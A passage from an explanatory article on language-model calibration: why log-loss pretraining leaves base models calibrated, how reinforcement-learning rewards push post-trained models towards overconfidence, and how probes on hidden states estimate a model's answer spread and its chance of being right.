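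A model could plausibly predict its own answer spread before writing when the question is about a capital city. This is much less plausible for a long arithmetic problem, where the model may have no way to compute its answer until it has worked through the steps. The theory therefore implies that base models should be calibrated where they can make this prediction, and gives no reason to expect calibration elsewhere.

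Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only part of this argument. They fully prove that calibration is equivalent to the absence of a loss-reducing adjustment. They then assume that pretraining leaves no *easily learned* adjustment that would lower the loss. This assumption is fairly weak, because it allows the model to fall short of the best possible one as long as the remaining improvements are hard to learn. A 2024 theorem by Błasiok and colleagues supports a version of it for idealised training. The link between self-prediction and easy learning is also incomplete. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make the correction if it received the values of s and g, but not that training would find such a circuit.

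The assumption helps explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident. Their developers often continue training after the loss on new images starts to rise, because accuracy is still improving. Developers of language models watch the loss and stop training before it rises.

### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four collections: grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level maths (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models (SimpleQA). They put five worked examples in every prompt and drew 50 replies per question at temperature 1.

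The examples in the prompt led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for maths, after a chain of thought. For the full-sentence style, the researchers varied the sentence structure of the examples so that the model would phrase the same answer in many ways. If calibration depended on particular strings rather than on meanings, this style should have disrupted it.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, because it biases the top answer's share upward, which would make a calibrated model look slightly overconfident.

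Model size made no clear difference to calibration. Some models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and accuracy did not correlate with calibration error across base models. Earlier studies had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so the effect of size may depend on the kind of test. A small model that is often wrong can still be calibrated if it spreads its answers widely.

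### How post-training makes the spread too narrow

Log loss rewards a model for matching its probabilities to frequencies, but many post-training rewards do not. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models on maths and code, software gives each sampled answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that the objective is then accuracy rather than a proper scoring rule, and that overconfidence is the expected result.

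Suppose a question has two possible answers and, given everything a model has learned, one has a 60% chance of being right and the other 40%. If the model samples them in those proportions, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always gives the likelier answer, its expected reward is 0.60. Training therefore pushes the likelier answer's share of samples towards 100%, though that answer still has only a 60% chance of being right.

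A different reward can remove this incentive. *Narrow Decision Models* describes one that subtracts the probability the model gave to the sampled answer. A right answer with a probability of 60% then earns 0.4, and a wrong one with a probability of 40% earns −0.4. On average, this moves the probabilities in the direction that lowers the Brier score, at least when the model chooses from a fixed list of options. However, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that maximising accuracy and minimising calibration error require conflicting changes to a model's parameters, and they propose a method that trains for the two separately.

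Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Their most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The first is the base model. The second had *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to predict example replies using the same log loss as in pretraining. The third had supervised fine-tuning followed by *direct preference optimisation*, which trains on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. The third version was significantly miscalibrated. The first two were better calibrated, as we would expect if log loss keeps the spread calibrated.

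That comparison covers a single family of small models, so it can't establish that supervised fine-tuning is harmless in general. Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the damage specifically to reinforcement learning in their 2025 abstract, but to instruction-tuning procedures in the ICLR 2026 version of the paper.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left the models overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data. The study measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token after the model had reasoned, so it supports the contrast between training methods but doesn't measure the answer spread.

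*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives more direct evidence on the spread, from an analysis of 265,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Students on a graduate course had sampled 50 replies per question at temperature 1. The table gives results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model and prompt | Average top-answer share | Top answer right | ECE |
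|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, plain prompt | 76% | 40% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain prompt | 80% | 52% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 89% | 48% | 0.41 |

The largest model gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than the mini version. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its replies matched, and its top answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. Shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement came from an option's position in the list rather than its content.

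The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the main comparison on 48 questions using known versions, and GPT-4.1 again had a higher top-answer share than the mini version but the same accuracy. These results fit the expected effect of post-training, but the study included no base version of GPT-4.1, so they can't show that post-training was the cause.

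### Chain of thought and reasoning models

The mechanism behind calibration should fail if a model can't predict its final answer until it has finished reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on maths problems when they answered immediately but miscalibrated when they reasoned first.

Surprisingly, they became underconfident. If a model produces 50 chains of thought on one problem, and 30 reach the right answer while 20 contain slips that lead to many different wrong ones, the top answer has a 60% share. But if most problems follow this pattern, the top answer will almost always be right, because the slips rarely lead to the same wrong answer. A report of 60% would match the spread but greatly understate the model's reliability.

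Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on the grade-school problems, but overconfident on the harder set, so reasoning doesn't seem to change calibration in one direction. In Ding's data, it lowered the calibration error of GPT-4.1-mini, apparently because it raised accuracy while the top-answer share stayed almost the same. This shows that a chain of thought can reduce existing miscalibration. It doesn't contradict the theory, which makes no prediction for post-trained models.

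Models trained to reason add another complication, because they may repeat the same wrong answer across samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so everything else about the model stayed the same. He drew eight answers per problem on five benchmarks and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of 500 maths problems, it rose from 30% to 49%.

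Models were wrong less often with reasoning on, so the increase in matching errors might have come from comparing different sets of problems. When Althoubi restricted the analysis to problems that each model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, reasoning still made matching errors more common in all nine comparisons that had enough data. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence against an error than it would be if mistakes were independent.

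He did not test calibration, and the overall effect of reasoning on it is unclear. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%, which would tend to offset the harm from concentrated errors. He also sampled at temperature 0.6, which makes answers agree more than they would at temperature 1. Both his study and Ding's used models from 2025, and neither included base models, so they add evidence but do not replicate the theory's central test.

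### Testing whether a model can learn its own spread

The theory also suggests a way to predict, without knowing any right answers, which models are calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues added a small *adapter* to each model, a set of extra weights that can be trained while the original weights stay fixed. They sampled 50 replies to each question from the original model, reduced them to short answers, and trained the adapter to produce those answers with the same frequencies from the question alone. For chain-of-thought replies, the adapter had to produce the answer the model would have reached, without generating the reasoning first.

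They then scored the adapter on 2,000 held-out maths problems by taking its log loss and subtracting the lowest loss that any predictor of the spread could achieve, so a perfect adapter would score zero. They tested five Qwen2.5 base models with three styles of reply each. The original model was well calibrated where the adapter could predict the spread well.

The pattern matches the theory, but the evidence is weaker than fifteen data points would suggest. Most of the combinations with poor predictions and poor calibration used chain of thought, so the correlation largely reflects the finding that reasoning disrupts calibration. The most useful exception is the smallest model answering in full sentences. It used no chain of thought, yet the adapter predicted its spread poorly and it was poorly calibrated.

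An adapter also differs from a spread probe because it changes the model's computation. Its success indicates that the model could easily *learn* to predict its spread, but doesn't establish that the original model's hidden states already encode it.

### Where the theory stops

Calibration holds only on average over a set of questions, so opposite errors can cancel out, as with the model that is underconfident on geography and overconfident on sport. Under the theory, training should still remove both errors if the model can easily tell the two subjects apart and can predict its own answers, because it could then lower its loss by correcting each subject separately. The same argument explains how one model could be calibrated on both trivia and maths. It is weaker for groups of questions that are hard for the model to recognise.

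The theory also covers only the top answer. In the bridge example, it gives a reason to expect that a base model's top answers with a 60% share, like 1932, are right 60% of the time, but not that lower-ranked answers with a 24% share, like 1933, are right 24% of the time. Calibrating the entire spread would require a far larger family of adjustments, one for every possible pattern of probabilities, and Nakkiran and colleagues consider that family too large for a model to learn.

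Calibration also depends on the test questions resembling the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Log loss rewards a model for predicting what people write, so if most text on a subject repeats a myth, a model can lower its loss by repeating it. Its answer spread may then match how often people write each answer rather than how likely each answer is to be true. This is less of a problem for ordinary trivia, where the answers people write down are usually right.

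Finally, log loss applies to the model's probabilities at temperature 1, and any other temperature changes the spread. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, agreement among a forecasting model's answers fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2, while accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. The same model can therefore look overconfident or underconfident depending on the temperature, even though temperature hardly affects its accuracy over most of this range.

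### Correcting the spread after training

An analyst can also use temperature to improve calibration, by trying several temperatures on questions with known answers and keeping the one at which the answer shares best match the accuracy. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb et al., 2025) found that a single well-chosen temperature improved the calibration of answers grouped by meaning, whether or not the model had a source text to consult.

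More flexible corrections can change the whole spread. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Calibration*, first convert each reply into an answer from a fixed set, such as a rating from 1 to 5. They then use past cases to estimate how often each answer was right when the model produced a given spread:

$$f(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{right answer} \mid \text{model's spread} = q\right]$$

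Here q is the list of shares, and the right answer is a list with a 1 in the correct position and 0 elsewhere, so f(q) is a corrected list of probabilities. Suppose a model's spread favours a rating of 5, but items with this spread usually deserved a 4. The correction moves weight to 4, and the system can output 4 instead of 5.

Choosing the answer with the lowest expected error under the corrected spread is, on average, the best strategy for anyone who sees only the model's spread. This is guaranteed for the exact function f, but analysts have to approximate f from limited data. In experiments, Tomov and colleagues found that the approximation consistently improved answers across several kinds of task. ECE was mostly unrelated to the size of the improvement, because a large calibration error does no harm if correcting it would leave the chosen answer unchanged.

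These methods can extract useful probabilities even from post-trained models. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) calculated the probabilities of predefined phrases from their token probabilities and added up those with the same meaning. On 200 short market commentaries, these totals gave the right category 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for probabilities the same model wrote out as numbers. The totals also had a better Brier score.

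Dixon also ran a controlled experiment in which he could calculate the correct probabilities exactly. Before correction, the uncertainty in the phrase probabilities of two small OpenAI models had almost no correlation with the uncertainty the evidence warranted (about −0.001). After a correction fitted on 240 scenarios, the correlation was 0.74. Prediction sets built to contain the correct probabilities 90% of the time did so in 94% of new cases for one model and 90% for the other.

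As with Xaurora's forecasts, a correction can't supply missing information. Relabelling GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers in Ding's data as 52% likely to be right would not show which ones are right. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was only 0.20 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions.

Corrections can also depend on the prompt. In Dixon's experiment, paraphrasing the prompt left the results within a preset margin in 94% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions reduced those figures to 71% and 81%. A correction fitted to one layout may therefore need refitting when the layout changes.

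## Whether the spread is encoded before the answer

Nakkiran and colleagues' adapter experiment left open whether an unaltered model's hidden states already encode its answer spread. They must when the reply is a single letter from A to D, because the hidden state just before the letter determines the probability of each letter, and so the whole spread. The question is harder when replies diverge later. A reply that begins "The capital is" can still end in Canberra or Sydney, and 1932 and 1933 may share their opening tokens. In such cases, the first token's probabilities provide little information about the spread.

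Early spread probes recovered only one number per question. Ghosh and colleagues' probes predicted whether a question's answers varied more than the median. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict *semantic entropy*, which rises as a model's answers spread over more meanings. Neither measure identifies the alternative answers. For example, a 60–40 split between 1932 and 1933 has the same semantic entropy as one between 1932 and 1832.

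### Probes for numerical answers

Numbers allow a more detailed test, because a spread of numbers has a centre, a width and tails. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave series of numbers to Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, and had it write the next number. The model writes one digit at a time, and the first digits don't determine the number's size. After "12" it can stop, add a decimal point or continue to "1234". If a hidden state reveals the number's size before the model writes the first digit, that state encodes more than the next token.

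For each series, the researchers sampled 100 continuations at temperature 1, leaving out the least likely tokens at each step. They recorded the hidden states of the last eight layers at the comma that ended the series. They then trained small neural networks on those hidden states to predict the mean, the median and other features of the 100 samples.

Ordinary regression struggles when some targets are near 0.001 and others near 10,000, because errors on the largest numbers dominate the loss. Piskorz and colleagues therefore split the prediction into two steps. One part of the probe predicts the order of magnitude, which is the exponent m in

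$$m = \lfloor \log_{10} |y| \rfloor$$

The other part predicts the number divided by 10^m. For 1,932, m is 3, so the scaled value is 1.932. On the data with the narrowest range, this design had 33–42% less squared error than a plain network trained on the same hidden states.

To recover the width of the spread, they trained probes to predict seven *quantiles*, from the 2.5th percentile of the samples to the 97.5th. The loss for a predicted quantile q at level τ, given a sample y, is

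$$L_\tau(q, y) = \max\big(\tau\,(y - q),\; (1-\tau)\,(q - y)\big)$$

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for each unit by which the prediction falls below a sample and 0.05 for each unit by which it exceeds one. Slightly raising the prediction reduces the loss on the samples above it and increases the loss on those below. These effects balance when 95% of the samples lie below the prediction, so minimising the loss trains the probe to predict the 95th percentile. The method doesn't assume a particular shape for the spread.

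The probes identified the order of magnitude correctly more than 90% of the time. On series with values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error for the predicted mean was 0.006. Using the average of the series as the prediction gave 0.035, and repeating its last value gave 0.087. The predicted intervals also contained about the right share of the model's samples, at least on data like the training data:

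| Training data for the probe | Test data | Model's samples inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic series | New synthetic series | 90.5–91.3% |
| Real series from 31 collections | Other series from the same collections | 88.5% |
| Real series from four-fifths of the collections | Series from the remaining collections | 82.1% |
| Synthetic series | Real series | 67.7% |

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages. On the series between −1 and 1, the predicted median was off by 0.05 on average, but the two outermost quantiles were off by about 0.6, so the probes recovered the centre of each spread much better than its tails.

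It is less clear that the model itself had computed the spread by that point. The hidden state also carries information about the series, and a flexible probe might use this to compute its own forecast, which could resemble the model's. Comparing the probe with simple baselines, such as the average of the series, can't rule that out. A stronger control would be to train the same kind of probe on the series alone, or on another model's hidden states.

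### A faithful probe of an overconfident spread

The intervals in the table are for the model's own samples, not for the true next value. Suppose the model's spread has a standard deviation of only 1, but the truth typically differs from its centre by 2 units. A perfect probe would give 90% intervals that contained 90% of the model's samples. If the errors followed a bell curve, those intervals would contain the truth only 59% of the time, so they would be badly overconfident as predictions of the true value.

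Piskorz and colleagues compared only single-number predictions with the true next value. The mean squared error was 0.0562 for the probe's predicted mean, 0.0555 for the average of the model's 100 samples, and 0.0717 for a Gaussian process, a standard statistical forecasting method. The probe was about as accurate as an average of 20 to 25 samples, and a reading took 0.034 seconds, compared with 1.59 seconds to generate one sample. They did not test how often the true value fell inside the intervals, so the study does not show whether Llama-2's spread was calibrated.

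### How the spread changes during reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, its answer spread changes along the way. *Forking-path analysis* estimates the spread at every point in a chain of thought. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced the method with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They first generated one complete chain. At each token, they listed the alternatives to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. The spread at position t is the average over the possible next tokens w, weighted by their probabilities:

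$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid \text{text so far}) \times o_{t,w}$$

Here o_{t,w} is the list of answer shares among the continuations that begin with w. Suppose the next token is "by" 80% of the time and an opening bracket the other 20%. If 90% of the "by" continuations and 10% of the bracket continuations reach answer A, the share of A before that token is chosen is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

In one of their questions, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, had the most weight until the 34th token, when the model named Mia Sara instead and nearly all the weight moved to her. An estimate of the model's confidence in its eventual answer would have been about 40% at the start of the chain and about 100% at the end. Bigelow and colleagues found such sudden shifts in 27–43% of the questions in four sets of maths and knowledge problems, but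 in none of the simple coin-flip puzzles.

They suggest that language models may decide what to say as they go, whereas people usually plan their replies to some degree. Forks alone can't establish this, because a model that had encoded a 60–40 split from the start would also shift suddenly once it sampled a token that committed it to one answer.

Forking-path analysis requires generating about a million tokens per chain, and small samples make it noisy. With 30 continuations, the estimate for an answer with a true share of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured this noise by generating 1.77 billion tokens with two 8-billion-parameter models. With hundreds of continuations at each position, the curves became smooth except at genuine forks. Differences between independent batches shrank roughly with the square root of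 the sample size, as pure sampling noise would.

Their faster method looks for sudden changes and averages neighbouring positions between them. When they sampled at every fourth token, 30 smoothed continuations were about as accurate as 100 unsmoothed ones. The method is less reliable at the largest forks, where precision matters most. Smoothing made the estimates there slightly worse, and its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48–64% of the time.

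*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) uses similar resampling but at a temperature of 0.7, while *Forking Fast* uses 1, so their spreads aren't directly comparable.

### Predicting the spread partway through a chain

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether probes could replace this resampling, using Llama-3.2 3B Instruct. They used forking-path analysis to estimate the spread at each token, then trained linear probes to predict it from the hidden state at the same token. Their loss was the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero for a perfect prediction:

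$$\text{KL} = \sum_k o_t(k)\,\ln\frac{o_t(k)}{\hat{o}_t(k)}$$

Here o_t(k) is the share of answer k and ô_t(k) is the probe's prediction. Predicting a 60–40 split when the true split is 80–20 gives a loss of about 0.09.

A probe could do well just because the reasoning so far makes the answer obvious. Zur and colleagues therefore ran the same text through a different model, Gemma-2 2B, and trained probes on its hidden states to predict Llama's spread. At the eighth layer, the loss was 0.11 with Llama's own hidden states and 0.19 with Gemma's. A baseline that always predicted the most common answer had a loss of 0.85.

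Most of the predictive information was thus available to any model that processed the text. The gap between 0.19 and 0.11 may reflect information specific to Llama, but Gemma-2 2B is also smaller and may represent the text less well. The experiment used only ten questions, and the probes were tested on held-out token positions, apparently from the same chains. Neighbouring positions often have almost the same spread, so a probe could succeed by recognising the question. Tests on new questions, using hidden states from before the reasoning starts, would better show whether the model encodes its spread in advance.

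A larger study of fiction shows how much a text-only control can change the interpretation of probe results. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, collected 2,000 stories from four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They divided the stories into events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. Probes on hidden states predicted the types of at least the next four events better than a baseline that used only how common each type was. But predictors trained on numerical summaries of the text so far also beat that baseline. The hidden-state probes significantly outperformed both main text-only predictors only for the next event.

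### Alternatives that the model did not choose

Jung and colleagues' probes predicted what the model went on to write. An answer spread also includes answers the model could have written but didn't. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues looked for information about these alternatives inside the model. They call the presence of this information *branch awareness*.

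The researchers trained small models to find paths through graphs. Each prompt listed the connections in a graph that had two correct paths to the goal and one decoy path. The three paths shared no intermediate points. For problems that the model solved, the researchers compressed its hidden states over the prompt into short codes, and did the same for the paths. They calculated the *mutual information* between the two sets of codes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

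When the paths had four points, the prompt's codes in an ordinary next-token model shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. With six-point paths, the ratio fell to 1.45. A model trained to predict several tokens at once had a ratio of 1.82 on six-point paths and solved 85% of them, compared with 60% for the next-token model.

The information extended further ahead in some tasks than in others. When the models generated sentences from an artificial grammar, the information that the prompt's codes carried about upcoming computations fell by about four-fifths within ten tokens. On the shorter paths, the codes carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, which would make sense if the model worked backwards from the goal.

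These results suggest that a model can encode a valid alternative along with the answer it gives, but they don't show that it encodes how likely the alternative is. A model that took the second path 40% of the time could have the same ratio as one that took it 1% of the time. Both correct paths also follow from the connections in the prompt, so the hidden states may mark which points lead to the goal without representing either path as a possible reply.

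### When a probe finds nothing

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for unchosen paths in a much larger model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, and mostly did not find them. Each prompt described a graph with two possible first moves, A and B, and rewards at the ends of the paths. The model had to reply with the letter of the better move. A probe had to identify a particular point on the rejected path, out of six candidates, from the model's hidden state just before the reply.

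Sion fixed the method and the success criterion before running the main test. The test used pairs of graphs with the same best move but different rejected paths, and the probe had to be right about both graphs in a pair. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, close to the 2.8% expected from random guessing. A simple predictor that used features of the prompt and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

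Follow-up work showed that the probe couldn't reliably identify even the labels printed in the prompt next to the chosen move. An improved probe, which used the model's representation of each label in context, reached about 69% on pairs from the development data. But this result was also flawed, because only two points were possible at the relevant depth, and a predictor that identified the one on the chosen path could name the other by elimination. A predictor built to do this scored 82%.

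Sion then designed pairs of graphs that blocked this shortcut. The rejected path split into two continuations, and the graphs differed in which continuation led to a reward. The model's choice and its representations of the two candidates were identical in both graphs. A predictor that used only the choice and these representations would give the same answer for both graphs, so it could be right at most half the time.

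Sion also corrected the scoring. The original plan was to count the pairs in which both predictions were right, assuming that chance would give 25%. But a probe that always gives opposite answers for the two graphs gets both right half the time without any information about the path. In a simulation, such a probe met the original criterion for success every time, so Sion scored each graph separately against 50%.

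This time the probe passed two checks on the chosen path. It identified a point from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time and the correct continuation 75.6% of the time. On the rejected path its accuracy was 52.1%, statistically indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt gave the differing rules before introducing the candidates, accuracy rose to 70.3%. Both results are exploratory, and the second suggests that what a probe can recover depends on the order of the prompt.

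Sion warns that a representation may be present even if one instrument fails to detect it. In the number probes, for example, a plain network recovered less from Llama-2's hidden states than the two-step design did. Sion did not follow up the last experiment with one on 600 families of graphs, because it would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed.

Sion proposes four types of comparison, each of which supports a different claim:

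| Comparison | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative specificity | Changes an unchosen option while keeping the choice fixed | The signal tracks that option |
| Reconstruction resistance | Tests simpler predictors that see only the prompt, the choice or the candidates | Those predictors don't explain the signal |
| Prospective computation | Varies how much search the task requires and looks for matching internal changes | The model may work out alternatives in a particular way |
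| Causal intervention | Alters the encoded alternative and checks for the predicted effect | The information contributes to the model's behaviour |

A researcher could apply the first comparison to an answer spread by altering a question so that the second most common answer becomes more likely while the top answer stays the same. The output of a spread probe should then change. Zur et al. and Jung et al. used versions of the second comparison when they tested predictors based on the text.

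### Information that a model encodes but does not use

Sion did not carry out the fourth comparison, but a study of rhyme shows why it matters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete two-line poems. If the first line ends in "fright", for example, the model has to produce a rhyme several words later. Ma and Rui tested whether the hidden state at the line break already encoded that rhyme.

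In the largest model from each of three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), probes at the line break predicted the rhyming word much better than probes at later positions. By the usual standard for probes, these models encoded the rhyming word at the line break, before writing it. In ordinary prose, probes trained to predict eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies.

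They then used *activation patching* to test whether the models relied on this information. They ran a model on the poem with "fear" in place of "fright", saved the hidden state at the line break, and inserted it into the run with "fright". If the model uses the hidden state at the line break to choose its rhyme, the second line should now rhyme with "fear".

| Model | Rhyme changed after patching the line break | Rhyme changed after patching the first line's last word |
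|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% | 75% |

In the other 13 models, patching the line break changed the rhyme 0–7% of the time. Most of them apparently drew on the last word of the first line when generating the rhyme, although many also had readable rhyme information at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five *attention heads*, the components that move information between token positions. The percentages are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, but the contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large to be sampling noise.

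A successful probe of the answer spread could have the same weakness. It might recover a 60% share for the top answer from the hidden state at the end of a question, even if the model doesn't use that information to produce its answers.

Researchers have tried to change what models write by adding a fixed vector to their hidden states, a method called *steering*. Jung and colleagues steered models along a direction taken from a probe for events that change relationships. In OLMo-3.1-32B, strong steering raised or lowered the frequency of these events, as intended. It had no comparable effect in Gemma-4-31B, although probes predicted the next event about as well as in OLMo.

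Zur and colleagues steered Llama-3.2 towards particular answers. They calculated the average difference between hidden states from 500 runs that ended in the target answer and 500 that didn't, then added it as the model generated text. On one question about profit and loss, steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly often until the model wrote the word "loss", after which it almost never worked. Across four questions, the success of steering at each token had an average correlation of 0.64 with the target answer's share of the spread (both on logarithmic scales).

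This correlation shows that it is easier to steer the model to an answer while that answer still has a reasonable share of the spread. It doesn't show that the model uses an encoded estimate of the spread, because the word "loss" alone could block a switch to "profit". The steering vector also favoured one answer over the others instead of changing how uncertain the model was. A more direct test would alter the hidden state to lower a spread probe's reading from 95% to 60% while keeping the same top answer, then resample the model to see whether its answers varied correspondingly more.

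## Reading the chance of being right from hidden states

A spread probe, however accurate, only predicts what the model will answer. Someone who has to act on the answer wants to know how likely it is to be right. A correctness probe estimates that chance, using training on a record of which past answers were right.

### How a correctness probe is trained

The researcher labels each recorded hidden state h with y = 1 if the model's reply was right and y = 0 if it was wrong. The simplest probe multiplies every number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

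$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise the log loss on the marks. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the probe scores best when p matches the fraction of right answers among cases with similar hidden states. Bayes' rule splits that fraction, written as odds, into two factors:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(h \mid \text{right})}{P(h \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{share of answers right}}{\text{share of answers wrong}}$$

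Suppose the model in the bridge example was right on 60% of the probe's training questions, giving odds of 1.5. The probe's reading of 45% corresponds to odds of 0.82. Hidden states like this one must therefore be about 0.55 times (0.82 / 1.5) as common among right answers as among wrong ones. The 1.5 comes entirely from the choice of training questions, so a probe fitted to harder questions would give the same hidden state a different reading.

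If a correctness probe is trained on enough marked answers to similar questions, its estimate of the chance of being right can be far below the top-answer share for myths that the model always repeats, and far above it for maths problems where the model's errors are scattered.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) measured a model's confidence without a probe. They showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and took the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, later trained a linear probe on the hidden states at the exact words of the answer, and it detected errors better than existing methods.

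### A model that forecasts the news

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, by Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, tests correctness probes on news events. The main model tested is Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis built by further training Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct forecasts. The questions have short free-form answers, such as where a member of an Irish rap group would have his first court hearing on a terror charge (Westminster Magistrates' Court). Most prompts include several news articles. The model reasons, then gives an answer and a probability. The prompt also explains that the probability will be graded with a version of the Brier score, under which an honest probability gets the best expected score.

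Eternis co-wrote the study with Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Goodfire's AI agents ran the experiments autonomously with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the results.

Sarfati and colleagues began with the temperature sweep in which agreement among the model's replies fell by more than half while accuracy mostly stayed near 37%. They drew ten replies to each of 296 questions at ten temperatures. The average number of different answers per question rose from 1.9 to 3.5, but average stated confidence stayed near 50%, about 13 percentage points too high over most of the range. Accuracy fell only at the highest temperatures, to 33% at temperature 2, where 8% of the replies no longer contained a readable answer.

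They then trained correctness probes on each of the model's 36 layers, at seven points between the start and end of its reasoning. Each probe combined the hidden states of all the tokens up to that point. Probes that used only the prompt's hidden states already had an AUROC of about 0.76, so most of the information that separated right forecasts from wrong ones was available before the model began reasoning. The probe they chose used layer 21 late in the reasoning, and it summarised how features of the hidden state varied together across the text.

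On 3,020 forecasts for 302 questions, this probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The model was nearly calibrated when it stated low probabilities but overconfident when it stated high ones. Forecasts with a stated probability of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe's ECE is about as good as this test can show, because with 302 questions in ten groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score between 0.02 and 0.06 by chance, depending on how strongly correctness is correlated across the ten replies to each question. The choice of probe design seems to rest on results from the same test questions, which would make the probe's ECE slightly too low.

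The advantage in calibration held on two other news sources and on two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI that had no special training in forecasting:

| Model | Test questions | ECE of probe | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Same source as the training data | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Sports news | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Al Jazeera news | 0.140 | 0.178 |
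| GLM-4.7-Flash | Same source, improved articles | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Same source, improved articles | 0.102 | 0.255 |

### How much of the gain relabelling could supply

On the main test, the AUROC was 0.756 for one method and 0.758 for the other, so the probe separated right forecasts from wrong ones no better than the model's own figures did. Its only advantage was that it used a better scale.

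An analyst can correct the scale of a model's stated confidence without looking inside the model. *Isotonic regression*, a standard method, fits a table that converts stated figures into corrected ones, never giving a higher stated figure a lower corrected one. Fitting the table requires answers marked right or wrong, but so does fitting the probe, which has far more parameters to fit. The forecasting tests compared the probes only with uncorrected stated confidence, so for Eternis-Forecaster they can't show that using hidden states gave any benefit beyond this correction.

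Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". This model's self-report is already as informative as the probe, at least for ranking, and needs only a conversion table.

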